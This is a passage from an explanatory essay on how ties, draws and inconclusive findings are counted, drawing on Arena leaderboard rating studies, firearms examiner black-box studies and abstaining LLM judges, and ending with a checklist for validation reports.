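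Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned that interpretation in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search systems and 30,000 on models that process images. Draws made up about 30% to 40% of each set. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They compared this usual method with one that still predicted draws but did not update the ratings after them.

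| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These improvements are small. For the Bradley-Terry ratings of search systems, ignoring draws raised accuracy at predicting a win, loss or draw from 46.3% to 47.3%. This discarded about a third of the updates, but discarding the same number at random made almost no difference. Predicting fewer draws doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because ignoring draws gave a better trade-off at every threshold the researchers tried for how close two ratings had to be to predict a draw.

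The differences between the systems suggest that part of the problem is how they use draws. TrueSkill, which treats a draw as a performance gap too small to notice, much like the Rao-Kupper model, gained least from ignoring draws. Elo, which counts a draw as half a win, gained most. Tang and colleagues instead suggest that Elo gained more because it doesn't track how uncertain each rating is.

In an analysis of when draws occur, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 user queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely on queries with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. For example, two competent models will both correctly name the capital of France, so a user has little reason to prefer either answer. The gap between the competing models' ratings made little difference, and draws were only 4% to 11% less likely even among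 the most unequal tenth of pairings.

That last result fits poorly with *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, which found higher tie rates between closely matched models. The two studies may have counted different things. Tang and colleagues' draw rate of 30% to 40% is far above the other study's median tie rate of 11.4%, so they probably included votes for "both are bad". Two models of very different strength can both fail a hard query. Draws may therefore indicate relative ability once the analyst separates ties between good answers from ties between bad ones.

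How to count draws depends on what a leaderboard should measure. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 user queries. They draw on 60 easy ones, and of the other 40, A wins 30 and B wins 10. A scores 60% if each draw counts as half a win and 75% if draws are dropped. The 60% figure is closer to how much a typical user would gain by switching models, but it would change if users sent more easy queries. The 75% figure is better for comparing the models on queries that distinguish them. Tang and colleagues recommend that rating updates account for the query's properties, which would let a leaderboard report both. Their experiment measured predictions, so it doesn't show how many models would change rank.

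### How forensic scientists count "inconclusive"

The counting problem has had more serious consequences in forensic science, where courts hear the resulting error rates. Firearms examiners compare the marks on fired bullets or cartridge cases and report an identification if they conclude that the marks come from the same gun, an elimination if they conclude that the marks come from different guns, or "inconclusive". In black-box studies, researchers give examiners samples whose source only the researchers know, and record only the examiners' conclusions. According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), the first publications of such studies often divide errors by all determinations, including the inconclusive ones.

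*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports full counts for 4,320 bullet and 4,320 cartridge-case comparisons. The table shows these data counted in three ways, leaving out the few samples that were unsuitable or had no clearly recorded conclusion. The only definite error is a false identification for non-matching samples and a false elimination for matching samples.

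| How inconclusive findings count | Non-matching bullets | Matching bullets | Non-matching cartridge cases | Matching cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As right | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Excluded | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| As wrong | 66.2% | 23.4% | 51.5% | 25.6% |

The same 20 false identifications of bullets produce an error rate of 0.7% or 2.0%, or 66.2% if inconclusive findings are also counted as errors. An earlier report on the study, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), gave headline rates for bullets of 0.656% for false positives and 2.87% for false negatives, close to those in the first row.

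In selective prediction terms, the first row is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage. Examiners reached a definite conclusion on only 35% of the non-matching bullets, and 2.0% of those conclusions were wrong, so 0.7% of all non-matching comparisons ended in a false identification. Both figures are correct, but a juror who hears only "0.7%" will probably not guess that examiners reached no definite conclusion in about two thirds of these cases.

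*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) states that such studies almost always treat inconclusive items as correct. In *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed*, Faigman and colleagues (2022) accept that an "I don't know" category makes sense in casework but call its treatment in validation studies "seriously misleading". *A call for open science in forensics* adds that each examiner has a personal cutoff for calling a comparison inconclusive, and that this cutoff directly affects measured accuracy. The cautious observer in the earlier psychophysics example looked more accurate for the same reason.

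Researchers who run such studies dispute the description. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend a study of handwriting examiners against a similar criticism. They say they counted inconclusive decisions as neither errors nor correct answers because these decisions also lower the rate of true positives. They add that they published several rates, including the one their critic preferred. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a testing program in Houston, compares an inconclusive finding to the detection limit of a toxicology test, since a sample may not contain enough information for current methods.

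The false positive rate, like selective risk, means little without coverage, although a reader who also sees the true positive rate can detect heavy abstention. The defenders are right that "inconclusive" is sometimes the best answer, and counting every such finding as wrong goes too far. Of the 1,881 "errors" this produces on non-matching bullets, 1,861 don't link anyone's gun to a crime. The count still matters to an innocent gun owner, because it shows how often the comparison would fail to clear them.

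### When is an abstention a mistake?

Abstentions also carry information that all three ways of counting ignore. In this study, examiners called 65% of the non-matching bullets inconclusive, compared with 20% of the matching ones, so an inconclusive finding was about 3.2 times as likely if the bullets came from different guns. A court that treats such a finding as neutral would overlook some evidence in the defendant's favor.

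Psychologists Smith and Wells found a larger imbalance when they reanalyzed firearms data. Examiners reported 32% of actual mismatches as inconclusive but only 1% of actual matches, according to Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*. Smith argues that the examiners almost certainly knew that most of these inconclusive cases were mismatches. Smith and Wells suggest that examiners may not have reported them as mismatches because the response scale was flawed.

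The examiners may also have been following rules or habits that discourage eliminations. Participants in the bullet study said they were more cautious about eliminations because they didn't have the gun and didn't know how many shots separated the samples. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (AFTE is the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners) found stark differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different training and reporting norms, so the rate partly reflects local policy.

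The scale has three grades of inconclusive, from A, the closest to an identification, to C, the closest to an elimination. The bullet study's data suggest that these grades give useful information about whether bullets match. Among the bullets that examiners graded A or C, 74% of the 1,013 non-matching ones got a C, and 78% of the 163 matching ones got an A. The grades would be far too unreliable to convict anyone, but they are much better than guesses, and merging them into one category discards that information.

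To decide whether an abstention was a mistake, someone must separately judge whether the sample contained enough information. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a proficiency test in which almost half of the responses were inconclusive. The examiners' association accepts in a report that some inconclusive responses can be inappropriate, but according to the paper, the report gives no criteria for identifying them. In Houston, examiners have to record the reason for an inconclusive finding, and a second examiner agrees or disagrees with it. This checks consistency more than correctness, since both examiners may share the same habits.

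Evaluators of LLM judges can tell whether an abstention is correct by asking people in advance which pairs have a clear winner. They count an abstention as a missed verdict if the pair has a clear winner and as correct if people also found the pair unclear. TraceJudgeBench used this approach to show that strict prompts made judges declare ties when there were real differences.

Abstention rates in a test may also differ from those in ordinary work. Houston mixes mock cases into examiners' normal workload, and examiners sometimes recognize them. Undark (2026) reports that in the cases they recognized, examiners appeared to make fewer identifications and eliminations and called more of the cases inconclusive. Those cases may have differed from the rest, so this doesn't prove that knowing about the test made examiners cautious. But if it did, studies in which every participant knows about the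 test could understate how often examiners make wrong identifications or eliminations in real cases.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published a recommendation by leaders of its forensic science program to move away from a single error rate. Analysts would instead report whether they followed an approved method and how that method performed in tests on samples similar to the evidence in the case. Every figure in the table above averages over easy and difficult samples, and a low error rate on clean test bullets is a poor guide to the error rate on a badly damaged one. Reporting results for similar samples addresses this weakness.

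### Reporting the undecided cases

The way an evaluator counts undecided cases can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose two LLM judges each see 1,000 pairs with a known winner. Judge X gets 810 right and 90 wrong, and leaves 100 undecided. Judge Y gets 570 right and 30 wrong, and leaves 400 undecided.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Error rate on decided pairs | 10% | 5% |
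| Error rate, undecided counted as right | 9% | 3% |
| Error rate, undecided counted as half wrong | 14% | 23% |
| Error rate, undecided counted as wrong | 19% | 43% |

Judge Y has a lower error rate than judge X on two of the four measures and a much higher one on the other two. Counting undecided pairs as right gives the final error rate if a perfect reviewer settles them, and counting them as half wrong gives the expected rate if someone flips a coin. Counting them as wrong gives the share of pairs the judge did not decide correctly. If a reviewer gets a share r of the undecided pairs wrong, the overall error rate is 9% + 10% × r for judge X and 3% + 40% × r for judge Y. Judge Y is therefore more accurate overall only if the reviewer is wrong on fewer than 20% of the undecided pairs. It also sends the reviewer four times as many pairs as judge X.

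Comparisons between two models need the same treatment. If judges prefer model A in 40% of cases, prefer model B in 30% and leave 30% undecided, A wins 57% of the decided cases and scores 55% with half credit. But settling the undecided cases could put A's share anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the ranking depends on them. If A had won 55% of all cases outright, it would stay ahead however the rest were settled. Half credit is a reasonable summary when the undecided cases are true ties, but the full range is more honest when judges answered "can't tell", because they reached no verdict on those cases.

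A validation report should therefore state at least:

- the response options, and what the instructions told people and models to do when in doubt;
- coverage, both overall and for each kind of case, since 35% for non-matching bullets and 80% for matching ones would average out to something misleading;
- the error rate on decided cases;
- the results with undecided cases counted as right, as wrong and, where a coin flip is a realistic fallback, as half wrong;
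- who or what settles the undecided cases, and how accurately;
- whether the test left out cases that people had called ties, as SCOPE's did.

When people's labels include ties, scoring a judge only as right or wrong fails to distinguish naming a winner where people saw a tie from picking the loser. A table of the judge's verdicts against people's verdicts, with separate entries for ties and "can't tell", lets readers calculate whichever rate they need. The firearms study published its counts in this form, so its critics and defenders can calculate all the competing error rates from the same data.
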